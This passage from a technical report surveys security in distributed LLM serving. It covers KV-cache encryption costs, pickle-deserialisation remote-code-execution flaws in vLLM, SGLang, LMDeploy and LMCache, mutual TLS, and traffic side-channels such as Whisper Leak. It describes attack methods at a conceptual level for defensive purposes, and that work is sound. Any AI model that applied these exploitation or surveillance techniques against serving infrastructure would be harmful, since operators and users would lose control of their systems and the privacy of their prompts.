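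This is only 0.33 GB/s, far below other measurements. Cao gives 4 to 8 GB/s for one processor core running AES-GCM, a form of AES that also detects changes to the data. BoringSSL's *Add VAES + AVX2 optimized AES-GCM*, a code change to Google's encryption library, lists 3.96 GB/s on an AMD server processor and an 80–85% improvement with the new code. Biggers (2025) measured 35.2 GB/s in one thread on a newer AMD processor, in tests of AES-XTS, a disk encryption mode that doesn't detect changes. *Ascend-CC* (2024) reports about 1.6 GB/s even on the slow control cores of an Ascend accelerator.

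| Method | Speed | Time for the 3.3 GB cache |
|---|---|---|
| AES, as Luo and colleagues measured it | 0.33 GB/s | 9.9 s |
| AES-GCM on Ascend control cores | 1.6 GB/s | 2.0 s |
| AES-GCM on one server core (Cao) | 4–8 GB/s | 0.4–0.8 s |
| AES-GCM with BoringSSL's new code | about 7.2 GB/s | 0.5 s |
| AES-XTS in one thread (Biggers) | 35.2 GB/s | 0.09 s |
| KV-Cloak | 65 GB/s | 0.05 s |

Encrypting the cache at 4 to 8 GB/s would add 4% to 7% to the prefill time in Luo and colleagues' test. Sending the cache over a 45 Gbit/s link already takes about 0.6 seconds, and one or two cores could encrypt it piece by piece during the transfer.

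But complete systems can be much slower than the cipher alone. Yi and colleagues' VeilKV, which encrypts caches on the CPU, took a median of 555 ms for prompts of 512 to 767 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B. Those caches held 134 to 201 MB, so VeilKV ran at roughly 0.3 GB/s, about the same speed as Luo and colleagues' AES test. Yi and colleagues attribute the delay to encrypting on the CPU and copying data between the CPU and GPU. Luo and colleagues' figure is therefore plausible for a prototype, but it doesn't show that encryption has to be this slow.

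Encryption adds the most delay when the GPU has to wait for it. *PipeLLM* (2024) found significant overhead when a GPU in confidential mode keeps swapping caches with main memory, because each transfer includes encryption, and proposes encrypting the data in advance. LMCache doesn't encrypt these transfers. It encrypts a cache only when moving it from main memory to the shared store, where storage is usually slower than encryption.

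LMCache's encryption also takes up little space, adding 29 bytes to each chunk, which typically holds hundreds of kilobytes or more. Yu and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption expands the cache for 1,024 tokens of Llama 3 8B from 134 MB to about 17 GB. That expansion has no benefit when the cache is only being stored.

### Who holds the keys

If the operator is the attacker, as in Luo and colleagues' threat model, the encryption key has to stay in hardware that the operator can't read. KV-Cloak's secrets need the same protection. They take up only 898 KB for Llama 3.1 8B, but that is still much larger than an AES key, which is 16 or 32 bytes.

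LMCache keeps one master key in a file and derives each customer's key from it:

customer key = HKDF(master key, customer's salt).

HKDF is a standard function for deriving many keys from one master key. Anyone who has the master key can derive all the others, so Cao presents the scheme as protection against people outside the serving system, not as a way to keep customers' data apart inside it. The file names remain readable and contain the customer's salt and a hash of the content, so an observer can tell who stored what and whether two customers stored the same text.

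Stored caches need protection against changes as well as copying. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) overwrote part of a running model's cache with one from a different topic and steered the answer without changing the prompt. AES-GCM attaches a 16-byte tag to each chunk. If the chunk or tag has changed, LMCache discards the chunk and the server recomputes it. KV-Cloak has no such tag. VeilKV also ties each private cache to its owner and request, so an attacker can't substitute one valid cache for another. In Yi and colleagues' tests, VeilKV rejected all 493,640 altered or misdirected entries.

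### Deletion and retention

A service that deletes a conversation but keeps its cache still has the conversation in recoverable form. Copies may also survive in backups of the shared store. If every customer had an independent random key, the operator could make all copies of a customer's cache unreadable by destroying that key. This doesn't work with LMCache's derived keys, because the operator can recreate any of them from the master key. Replacing the master key makes every customer's stored cache unusable, and in August 2026 operators still had to replace the key by hand.

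Encrypting a stored KV cache doesn't clear the plaintext from the server's memory. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) recounts an attack called LeftoverLocals, in which researchers reconstructed a model's responses from data left in a GPU's local memory. An operator should overwrite this memory before another program can use it.

The only drawback of deleting caches sooner is extra computation, since the server can rebuild a cache from the text if the user returns. The same precaution makes sense for recurrent models, which keep a running summary of the conversation instead of separate keys and values for every token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that even a partial, noisy copy of this summary can leak information from an earlier private turn to an attacker.

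## Open connections between serving machines

An operator that encrypts its stored caches may still send the same data between machines as plaintext. vLLM's *Security*, the guide to version 0.16.0, describes all communication between nodes as "insecure by default". The warning covers tensor and pipeline parallelism, KV cache transfers, and the messages that PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath vLLM, uses to coordinate the machines. Operators have to protect this traffic themselves by putting the nodes on an isolated network. An earlier edition, *Security Guide*, contains the same advice.

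Much of the problem comes from PyTorch, whose distributed functions send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks. PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for the sake of speed. They don't consider this a bug, because they designed the functions only for internal networks.

The API key that a vLLM operator can set protects only some endpoints on the web server that receives customers' requests, and it doesn't protect connections between nodes. Anyone who can reach that server can use other endpoints to run the model without a key or to pause generation for everyone. vLLM's developers therefore recommend a reverse proxy, a separate server in front that forwards only the kinds of request the operator has approved.

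### What an intruder on the network could do

Suppose an intruder takes control of a forgotten test machine on the same internal network as the four workers. Network switches normally deliver data only to its destination, so to read the traffic between the workers, he would first have to redirect it through the test machine or break into a switch. He could then copy the activations, or the whole KV cache if the operator runs prefill and decoding on different machines, and reconstruct the prompt from either.

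An attacker in the same position could alter the activations, as the malicious worker did in Shi and colleagues' attack, but he would not need to run a worker himself. An execution check might then flag the honest worker whose output he had changed.

The intruder could also record a valid message and replay it. For example, a decoding machine may send a prefill machine a message that a cache can be freed. If the intruder resent that message later and the prefill machine didn't detect the repeat, it might free memory that another request was using. Where nodes accept connections without checks, he could present his own machine as a new worker and have the system send him activations directly.

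An intruder who only wants to stop the service can flood a machine with requests. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 contains an unbounded resource allocation vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in LMDeploy's disaggregated mode that lets anyone who can reach its proxy use up the machine's memory without logging in.

The most damaging attack is to run code on a node. The intruder can then read the node's memory, copy its weights and use its connections to attack the next machine. Many serving programs have allowed this because of how they read messages.

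### Messages that can run code

Before a program can send an object, such as a request with its tokens and settings, it must convert the object into bytes. JSON describes only values, such as text, numbers and lists. Python's pickle format can handle almost any Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include function calls. The receiving program follows the instructions as it loads the message, so the sender can decide what the receiver runs.

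Pickle is safe enough when a program loads a file that it saved itself. But if a program loads pickled data from a network socket without checking who is connecting, anyone who can reach the socket can run commands with that program's privileges.

In November 2025, Oligo Security described how this error had spread through serving software and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Oligo's researchers first noticed it in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications on Llama models. Llama Stack exchanged messages through the ZeroMQ library, using a function that receives and unpickles a message in one step. Meta switched to a JSON-based format in October 2024.

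Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. Some developers copied whole files from one another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both. Oligo doesn't show that vLLM copied the error from Meta, so Llama Stack may be only where the researchers first saw it.

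The developers responded in different ways. Modular replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact format that describes values much as JSON does. Nvidia added an HMAC, a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key:

tag = HMAC(key, message).

The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. This works only if the receiver checks the tag before unpickling the message. The check blocks messages from outsiders, who don't have the key, but not malicious messages from a node that does.

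Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed because vLLM had made a newer engine, V1, the default. But according to OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, the maintainers decided not to repair the old V0 engine because the repair would have been invasive and the flaw affected only tensor parallelism across several machines, which they thought few people used. Anyone who still runs V0 this way has to rely on a secure network. In November 2025, Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched and SGLang's fixes were incomplete, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025).

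Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. That total is a poor estimate of the number of vulnerable language-model servers, because Oligo searched for bytes that every ZeroMQ program sends when a connection opens, and many kinds of software use the library. Oligo also sells a product that detects these attacks, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

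### The same error in cache transfer

Disaggregated serving needs extra connections to move caches between machines, and developers repeated the error there. vLLM can use Mooncake, a system that spreads KV caches over several machines. *CVE-2025-29783* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes unsafe deserialisation when vLLM is used with Mooncake, on sockets that listened on all network interfaces. If a server has one interface for the internal network and another for the internet, such a socket accepts connections from both. vLLM 0.8.0 fixed the flaw. Six weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) described another flaw of the same kind in vLLM used with Mooncake, with the maximum severity score of 10.

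Operators can also believe that a connection is private when it isn't. PyNcclPipe, another cache-transfer component in vLLM, sends caches between GPUs and passes control messages through the CPU. vLLM's developers intended it to be reachable only through the private network whose address operators gave it. But by default PyTorch listened on all interfaces, whatever address it received, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*. Anyone who could reach the server through another interface could run code on it. vLLM 0.8.5 forces PyTorch to use the private interface.

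In LMDeploy's disaggregated mode, machines send one another a message when a cache can be freed. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that the program checked whether a message was of this type only after unpickling it, by which time any code in the message had already run. A caller could also choose which machine LMDeploy connected to and received messages from, so operators had to restrict the server's outgoing connections as well as block incoming connections to the message socket. Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026) dates the disclosure to 19 August 2026.

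Orca Security found three flaws of this type in SGLang that Oligo had not reported. Two of them allowed anyone to run code on a server that exposed SGLang's multimodal generation or disaggregation features to the network. The third was in code that handles crash dumps, which are records a program saves when it fails. Cullen, who wrote the advisory for the coordination centre CERT/CC, says version 0.5.10 addresses the vulnerabilities and advises operators to separate the ZeroMQ connections from the rest of the network.

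According to *CVE-2026-26220* (CVE Reports, 2026), LightLLM, another serving program, unpickled messages in its disaggregated mode and would not run if the connections carrying them were limited to the local machine. Operators therefore could not choose this safer setting. Vulners' *PT-2026-8395* lists versions before 1.2.0 as affected. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (September 2026) covers another critical deserialisation flaw in LightLLM.

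### LMCache in October 2026

A shared cache server is an especially attractive target because it holds data from many workers and customers. In LMCache's multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that workers reach through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run commands on this server by sending one message, without logging in. As in LMDeploy, the server unpickled data before checking the message type. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that every stable version since 0.3.9, released a year earlier, had the flaw and that no fix existed yet.

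By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, so operators can't share a cache between machines with this setting. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing clusters, made the server listen on every network interface instead. The official container images also ran the server as root, the account with full control.

Encrypting the stored caches would probably not have helped. The LMCache process must be able to use the master key, so an attacker who runs code as that process can most likely get the key and decrypt every customer's cache.

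A fix was available by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with MessagePack and accepts only message types on a fixed list. The example deployments now listen only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. Because the message format has changed, operators will probably have to upgrade all their nodes together.

Replacing pickle doesn't help if a service accepts commands by design. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more LMCache flaws published on 7 October, all in management or monitoring services that required no login. One service ran scripts that anyone on the network sent to it. Others let an attacker read login details from the server's settings, delete cached data, or change customers' quotas so that the server discarded their caches.

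A defence can introduce flaws too. vLLM keeps customers' caches apart with a value called a cache salt. In versions before 0.30.0, one request with a malformed salt could crash the engine if the operator used LMCache's multiprocess mode. The Hacker News reports that this flaw didn't let attackers run code.

### Disclosed flaws and known attacks

The table lists flaws in communication and cache-transfer code, with their severity on the CVSS scale, which runs to 10. Where it gives two scores, they come from different organisations or different versions of the scale.

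| Product | Component | Disclosed | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | messaging | October 2024 | 6.3 or 9.3 | JSON instead of pickle |
| vLLM | cache transfer with Mooncake | March 2025 | 9.0 | 0.8.0 |
| vLLM | cache transfer with Mooncake | April 2025 | 10.0 | 0.8.5 |
| vLLM, V0 engine | tensor parallelism across machines | May 2025 | 8.0 | none; V1 is unaffected |
| vLLM | PyNcclPipe cache transfer | May 2025 | 9.8 | 0.8.5 |
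| TensorRT-LLM | messaging | May 2025 | 8.8 or 9.3 | 0.18.2 |
| Max Server | messaging | June 2025 | – | MessagePack instead of pickle |
| Sarathi-Serve | messaging | November 2025 | – | none by November 2025 |
| LightLLM | disaggregated serving | February 2026 | 9.3 | 1.2.0 |
| SGLang | multimodal generation and disaggregation | 2026 | – | 0.5.10 |
| LMDeploy | disaggregated serving | August 2026 | 9.3 or 9.8 | 0.16.0 |
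| LMCache | shared cache server | October 2026 | 9.8 | 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp | server for splitting a model over machines | November 2026 | 9.8 | build b12658 |
| LMDeploy | proxy for disaggregated serving (flooding) | November 2026 | 7.5 | – |

These scores measure how much damage an attacker who reached the vulnerable component could do, not how many operators have exposed it. JFrog's 9.8 for LMCache, for instance, applies to a server that other machines can reach. By default they can't, so an attacker would first need access to the machine itself.

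Attackers may never have used most of these flaws. The LMDeploy flaw was not in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to CraftedSignal's *Remote Code Execution in LMDeploy via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026). On the day the LMCache flaws were disclosed, vuln.today had found no confirmed attacks that used them. But this is weak evidence, because JFrog's advisory gives operators no way to tell whether someone has already broken into their servers.

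Attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed the attacks in June 2026. The flaw let anyone with a valid key for the gateway, even one with few privileges, run commands on the machine. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that a second flaw, in a web framework LiteLLM uses, could remove the need for a key.

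The LiteLLM flaw was in a gateway, not in code that connects serving nodes. A gateway is easier to find and attack because customers' applications have to reach it, while a well-configured internal socket is invisible from outside. But an intruder who controls the gateway may have a connection to the serving network, and Horizon3.ai lists moving on to connected AI systems among the possible consequences. The intruder could then reach the sockets that vLLM's developers leave unprotected because they assume no intruder is on that network.

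### Why the direction of a connection matters

An open socket can be much less serious if it only sends data. When vLLM uses tensor parallelism across several machines, a primary machine broadcasts information to the others. In CVE-2025-30202, the broadcast socket listened on all interfaces, so anyone who could reach it could receive the same messages. vLLM's maintainers judged the data useless to an attacker because it consisted of the program's internal state. An attacker could still slow or block the broadcast by opening many connections and not reading from them.

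The maintainers' judgement holds only while the broadcast's contents stay the same. If a later version included the prompt's token IDs, anyone listening could look them up in the vocabulary and read the text.

The V0 engine's more serious flaw was that the other machines unpickled these broadcasts. To exploit it, an attacker had to take over the primary machine or redirect the others' connections to his own machine. Connecting to the primary and listening wasn't enough. Once he had done either, one malicious broadcast could run his code on every machine that received it.

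### What isolation stops

Machines outside an isolated network cannot send messages to the nodes inside it, so an outsider can't exploit even a badly written socket. Isolation also requires no changes to the serving software. This probably explains why vLLM's developers recommend it first.

PyNcclPipe shows why operators shouldn't rely on an address setting for isolation. vLLM's developers advise them to use a firewall that blocks all incoming connections except those to the port for customers' requests, and to open the internal ports only to trusted machines. Operators can test the firewall by trying to connect to each internal port from a machine outside the group. To guard against flaws like the one in LMDeploy, the firewall should also limit which machines the nodes can contact.

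Isolating a network offers no protection once an intruder controls any machine inside it, such as the test machine in the earlier example. One large shared network therefore gives less protection than a separate small network for each serving cluster.

### What mutual TLS stops

TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, encrypts traffic and detects changes to it. On the web, usually only the server proves its identity. If serving nodes used TLS this way, an intruder could open an encrypted connection and send a malicious message through it.

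With mutual TLS, both machines prove their identity to each other. The operator gives each node a private key and a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to that node. When Worker 3 connects to Worker 4, each checks the other's certificate and has the other prove it holds the private key. They then agree on fresh encryption keys for the connection. TLS also numbers the pieces of data it sends and attaches a tag to each, so the receiver can detect any piece an intruder altered or repeated.

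Mutual TLS prevents the intruder on the test machine from reading, altering or replaying messages, and from posing as a worker. He also can't deliver a malicious pickle message, because Worker 4 closes his connection before the serving program reads anything from it. He can still observe the size and timing of the traffic and try to overload the network.

Encryption would not slow a pipeline much. At the 4 to 8 GB/s that Cao gives for one processor core, encrypting the example prompt's 164 MB of activations takes 20 to 41 ms, and the 16 KB for each new token takes 2 to 4 microseconds. Tensor parallelism is harder to protect, because its many exchanges often go directly between GPUs, while TLS normally runs on the CPU. An operator could reasonably keep tensor parallelism inside one machine or a small isolated group and use mutual TLS for all traffic that leaves it.

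### A compromised node with a valid certificate

Suppose an attacker takes over Worker 3 through an unrelated flaw. Worker 3 still has its private key and certificate, so Worker 4 accepts the connection. Worker 4 decrypts the attacker's message, confirms that nobody has altered it since Worker 3 sent it, and passes it to the serving program. If that program loads the message with pickle, it runs the attacker's code. TLS doesn't prevent this because it is designed to protect messages in transit between the two machines, not to check whether their contents are safe. An HMAC doesn't prevent it either, since Worker 3 also holds the shared key.

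Certificates help limit how far the attacker can spread. Worker 4 needs to accept connections only from Worker 3, and a cache server does not need to accept management commands from any worker. If the operator enforces these rules, a stolen certificate gives access to a few services instead of the whole cluster. The operator can also revoke Worker 3's certificate after discovering the attack.

### What safe message formats stop

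If Worker 4 accepts only MessagePack or JSON messages of expected types, Worker 3 can't make it run code just by sending an object. Only this defence of the three addresses the pickle error itself, and it works against both outsiders and compromised nodes.

The receiver also has to check sizes before it reserves memory. Each token's activation takes up a known number of bytes, so worker 4 can reject any message whose length doesn't match. It can also reject any request for more tokens than the model supports. Without these checks, a message containing only ordinary numbers can still exhaust the machine's memory.

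Programs that never use pickle can still run an attacker's code if they mishandle memory. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, has an optional server that splits a model over several machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw that let a sender make this server write outside the memory set aside for the data. The server has no authentication, and the project's documentation calls it "fragile and insecure". Faisal reports that this was the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks, and that nobody had reported an attack. *CVE-2026-103764* (OffSeq, 2026) describes a Mooncake flaw of a related type, in which a program uses a memory address from an untrusted source.

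A safe format doesn't stop Worker 3 from copying the prompts it processes or from sending well-formed activations with harmful values, such as those in Shi and colleagues' attack.

Operators of a volunteer network like Petals can't isolate its servers, because the service has to accept connections from people it doesn't know. Certificates can show that a server is the same one a client used yesterday, but not that its owner is honest. A malicious client could also send a message that runs code on a volunteer's computer. Every participant therefore has to treat each message as potentially hostile, whoever signed it.

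## What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the contents of a packet but leaves its size, direction and timing visible. TLS adds a small, roughly constant number of bytes to each message, so longer text still makes a longer packet. Chat services stream each answer in small pieces as the model generates it, which gives an observer hundreds of measurements per answer. Internet providers, governments and strangers on the same Wi-Fi network could collect these measurements.

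### Token lengths

In early 2024, many chat services sent each token in a separate packet. If every packet carries 100 bytes of fixed data, packets of 104, 107 and 103 bytes contain tokens of four, seven and three characters. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used a language model to turn such sequences of token lengths into plausible sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

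Some providers then began disguising token lengths. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network company Cloudflare added text of random length to each token it streamed, and that OpenAI padded its web chatbot's traffic. Many APIs, which programs use to reach a model, now put several tokens in one packet, so an observer sees only their combined length.

### Whisper Leak

An observer who can't reconstruct the words may still be able to recognise the topic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this on 28 models from major providers with a single topic, the legality of money laundering.

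The researchers generated 100 phrasings of a question on the target topic and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces to make every query different, so that caching wouldn't distort the timing. They recorded the size and arrival time of each encrypted piece of the answers and trained three types of classifier to identify the target topic. They held back 20 of the phrasings for testing.

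A classifier's recall is the share of target conversations it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target. McDonald and Bar Or scored classifiers by their average precision over all levels of recall, a measure on which guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 98%, but its table shows only 12 models above that.) Packet sizes were enough for most models, while classifiers that used only timing never scored above 86%.

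These scores come from a test in which target conversations were common. To estimate how the attack would perform in surveillance, McDonald and Bar Or projected its precision if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model and provider | Tokens per packet | Score | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
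| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 1.0 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Precision drops so sharply because false alarms come from a much larger group. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags,

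precision = r / (r + 10,000 · f).

This formula gives the repeated figure of 10.5% if there was a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations. The 100% figures therefore probably mean that the classifier made no mistakes in a test of that size. That test is too small for such a rare topic, because a classifier with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations could still average one in every 780. At that rate, it would produce about 13 false alarms for every target conversation, and its precision would be only 7% even if it caught every target.

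McDonald and Bar Or warn that these precisions are extrapolations and that real traffic may differ. Real users also ask about tax evasion and bank fraud, and the answers may look much like those about money laundering. But the attack on GPT-4o kept improving with more training data, up to about 121,000 conversations in total. An observer could also watch one person over many conversations and rely less on any single result.

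### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't reply. OpenAI adds a field of random text to each streamed piece. Microsoft copied this method in Azure, and Mistral added a similar field.

On GPT-4o mini, Azure's padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft says in its blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) that the attack is no longer a practical risk on Azure. Despite the high remaining score, this is plausible for rare topics, because in the main test the attack scored 93.4% on the same model without padding, and its projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%. The padding is less reassuring where the topic is common, for example on a medical chatbot, where the observer mostly wants to know which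 illness the user is asking about.

Padding added by the provider may also disappear before it reaches the user. If a medical company builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API, for example, its server may receive tokens in batches but stream them to the patient one at a time, so an observer near the patient sees individual token lengths again. Zhang and colleagues classified conversations on such a chatbot into ten medical or ten legal topics with 92% and 89% accuracy, compared with 73% and 81% on the GPT-4o API itself. Of the seven kinds of deployment they examined, only the large vendors' own chatbots had full protection.

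Their attack, NetEcho, also tries to reconstruct the whole conversation. The attacker first records the traffic from his own conversations with the service. He finds the conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's and has a language model write similar text with matching lengths. He can then send the guessed prompt to the service and check whether the resulting traffic resembles the victim's. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. Their medical prompts all asked the model to choose a disease from a list, so free conversation would probably be harder to recover.

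### Bursts from speculative decoding

Many services speed up decoding by having a small model guess the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. This method, speculative decoding, produces several tokens at once when the text is predictable and a single token when the first guess is wrong.

The traffic pattern depends on the text. For example, a model might produce a stock phrase such as "consult your doctor" in one burst but an unusual drug name over several passes. Padding each token to the same length doesn't hide this difference, because four tokens still take up more space than one.

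In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested the leak on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client. The attacker had recorded 30 answers to each of 50 medical questions. Using packet sizes, the attacker identified the question in 77.6% of cases when the model's answers varied little and in 24% when they varied more, compared with 2% for random guessing. When users rephrased the questions, the highest success rates against three other forms of speculative decoding ranged from 19% to 40%.

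An earlier attack by Carlini and Nasr uses the timing of packets instead of their sizes, according to the abstract included in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026). When Wei and colleagues tested this kind of attack, it identified at most 14.4% of the questions, and 6.4% under simulated heavy load. Packet sizes don't change when the server or network is busy.

### Counting tokens between workers

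An observer on the encrypted link between Worker 1 and Worker 2 could work out the lengths of the prompt and the answer from the size and number of transfers. At 16,384 bytes per token, a prefill transfer of 8.2 MB means a prompt of about 500 tokens. The prefill pass also produces the first token of the answer, so if 299 transfers of 16 KB follow, the answer has 300 tokens.

An eavesdropper can't infer token lengths from the size of the encrypted messages between workers, because the activation for "I" is as large as the one for "hospital". Speculative decoding would also make it harder to estimate the number of output tokens by counting passes. If the workers check four guesses at a time, each pass sends activations for five tokens whether or not the guesses are right, so sixty passes could produce anywhere from 60 to 300 tokens.

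Lengths can still reveal something about the content. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which the length of a translation revealed its language. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarisation and programming. Using only the users' encrypted requests, they got 51.7% right, compared with 16.7% for guessing, largely because prompts in different categories had different lengths.

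Counting is easiest in a network like Petals, where each client has its own connections to the servers. In a busy data centre, workers process many requests together. With 32 users, each decoding transfer would be about 524 KB, and the observer would see only the total.

In disaggregated serving, the size of a KV cache transfer can also reveal how much of a prompt was already cached. *NetKV* (2026) describes sending only the part of the cache that the receiving machine doesn't already have. In the example model, if that machine already has the cache for 2,000 tokens of a 2,500-token prompt, the transfer shrinks from 819 MB to 164 MB. An observer who can estimate the full length from the user's request can then work out the cached portion, which a fellow user can only infer from response times.

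Published measurements support the counting but don't test an attack. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) found that traffic grew about 2.5 times when the answer went from 128 to 512 tokens. This matches the calculation for a 128-token prompt:

(128 + 512 − 1) / (128 + 128 − 1) ≈ 2.5.

*LLMPrism* (2025) reconstructs the timelines of training jobs from the sizes and times of data flows at network switches, to help operators find faults. In *NVBleed* (2025), an attacker on a public cloud used traffic counters for the link between GPUs to recognise 3D characters that another customer was rendering. There appears to be no published attack that infers prompts or topics from encrypted links between language-model workers. The evidence that encrypted traffic reveals topics comes from user-facing connections.

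### Traffic that depends on expert routing

In some models, the amount of data sent between machines depends on the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different machines, the amount each machine receives depends on the router's choices, as *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains.

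*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reports that an attacker who knows which experts handled each token can recover the text. The attacker in *MoEcho* (2025) sees only how many of the prompt's tokens each expert processed, but during decoding he can follow the sequence of experts token by token.

Even the totals for each expert reveal information about the input. *CipherGenome* (2026), which applies a mixture-of-experts model to DNA, used these totals to identify which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from. The classifier was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Padding every expert's share to the largest in its layer cut the accuracy to 8.9% and increased the amount of data sent by 38%. Full padding removed the leak but required 2.71 times as much data.

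In that test, the program coordinating the experts had access to the counts. A network observer would see only each machine's total, usually for many users at once, and would therefore probably learn less.

An operator could hide the routing by sending every token to every machine. *INC-MoE* (2026) considers this for speed and calculates that, with 64 experts on four machines and eight experts per token, it uses only about 9% more data than sending each token just to the machines it needs, because most tokens have to go to all four anyway. With 32 machines, the same formula gives about 4.2 times as much data as sending tokens only where they are needed.

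### Padding, batching and constant-rate sending

| Method | What it hides | What remains visible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | exact token lengths | timing, number of packets, average sizes | 5 to 8.7 times the text's bytes with up to 48 bytes per packet |
| Padding to a fixed size | all differences in size | timing and number of packets | 230 times the text's bytes with 1,024 bytes per packet |
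| Batching | single token lengths and short bursts | the length and pace of the batches | a delay while each batch fills |
| Fake packets | which packets are real | weakened patterns of size and timing | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Constant-rate sending of fixed-size packets | sizes and timing during the answer | when the stream starts and ends | continuous traffic and a short delay |

Fixed-size padding reduced the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' attack to that of guessing. Random padding of up to 48 bytes worked almost as well on two forms of speculative decoding, but left accuracy at 27–34% on a third. Combining the tokens from 20 passes cut accuracy from 49–100% to 9–52%.

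McDonald and Bar Or found that batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. But GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they don't know why. Fake packets lowered its score to 93.3%.

Fixed-size padding adds less data than the factor of 230 suggests. A padded 500-token answer would be about 512 KB, smaller than many photographs. Packets also carry other data, about 264 bytes each in DeepSeek's API, so whole packets would grow only about fivefold.

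Constant-rate sending could have low overhead for text too. If a server sent one 1,024-byte packet every 50 milliseconds, each packet would have room for about 200 tokens, and the user would wait at most 50 milliseconds longer. The stream would use about 20 KB per second. The server could also hide the answer's length by sending for a full minute, which would use 1.2 MB in total. Compatibility is probably a bigger obstacle, because Zhang and colleagues warn that changes to the standard streaming format can break existing applications.

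Constant-rate sending is much harder between workers, because prefill sends far more data at once than decoding. At 20 tokens per second, decoding needs 328 KB per second on each link. A 10,000-token prompt would take more than eight minutes to send at that rate. To send it in one second, the link would have to carry 164 MB per second constantly, 500 times what decoding needs.

Padding prompt transfers to a few standard sizes would take fewer resources. If the workers rounded each prompt up to the next power of two in tokens, a 10,000-token prompt would look like one of 16,384 tokens and take up 268 MB. Padding would never more than double the size of a transfer, and the observer would learn only a range for the prompt's length. The workers could also send fake transfers after the answer ends to disguise its length. But *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) warns that an observer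 who watches many rounds of communication can eventually tell real traffic from fake.

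## Trusted hardware for inference

A worker's owner can read the prompt in the machine's memory even when the links are encrypted and padded. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this by having the processor block all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading the protected memory. In well-configured systems, a TEE slows inference by a few per cent, whereas homomorphic encryption takes over a minute per token. But the protection depends on secret keys inside the chip, and in 2025 researchers extracted some of those keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

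### From the user's prompt to the encrypted reply

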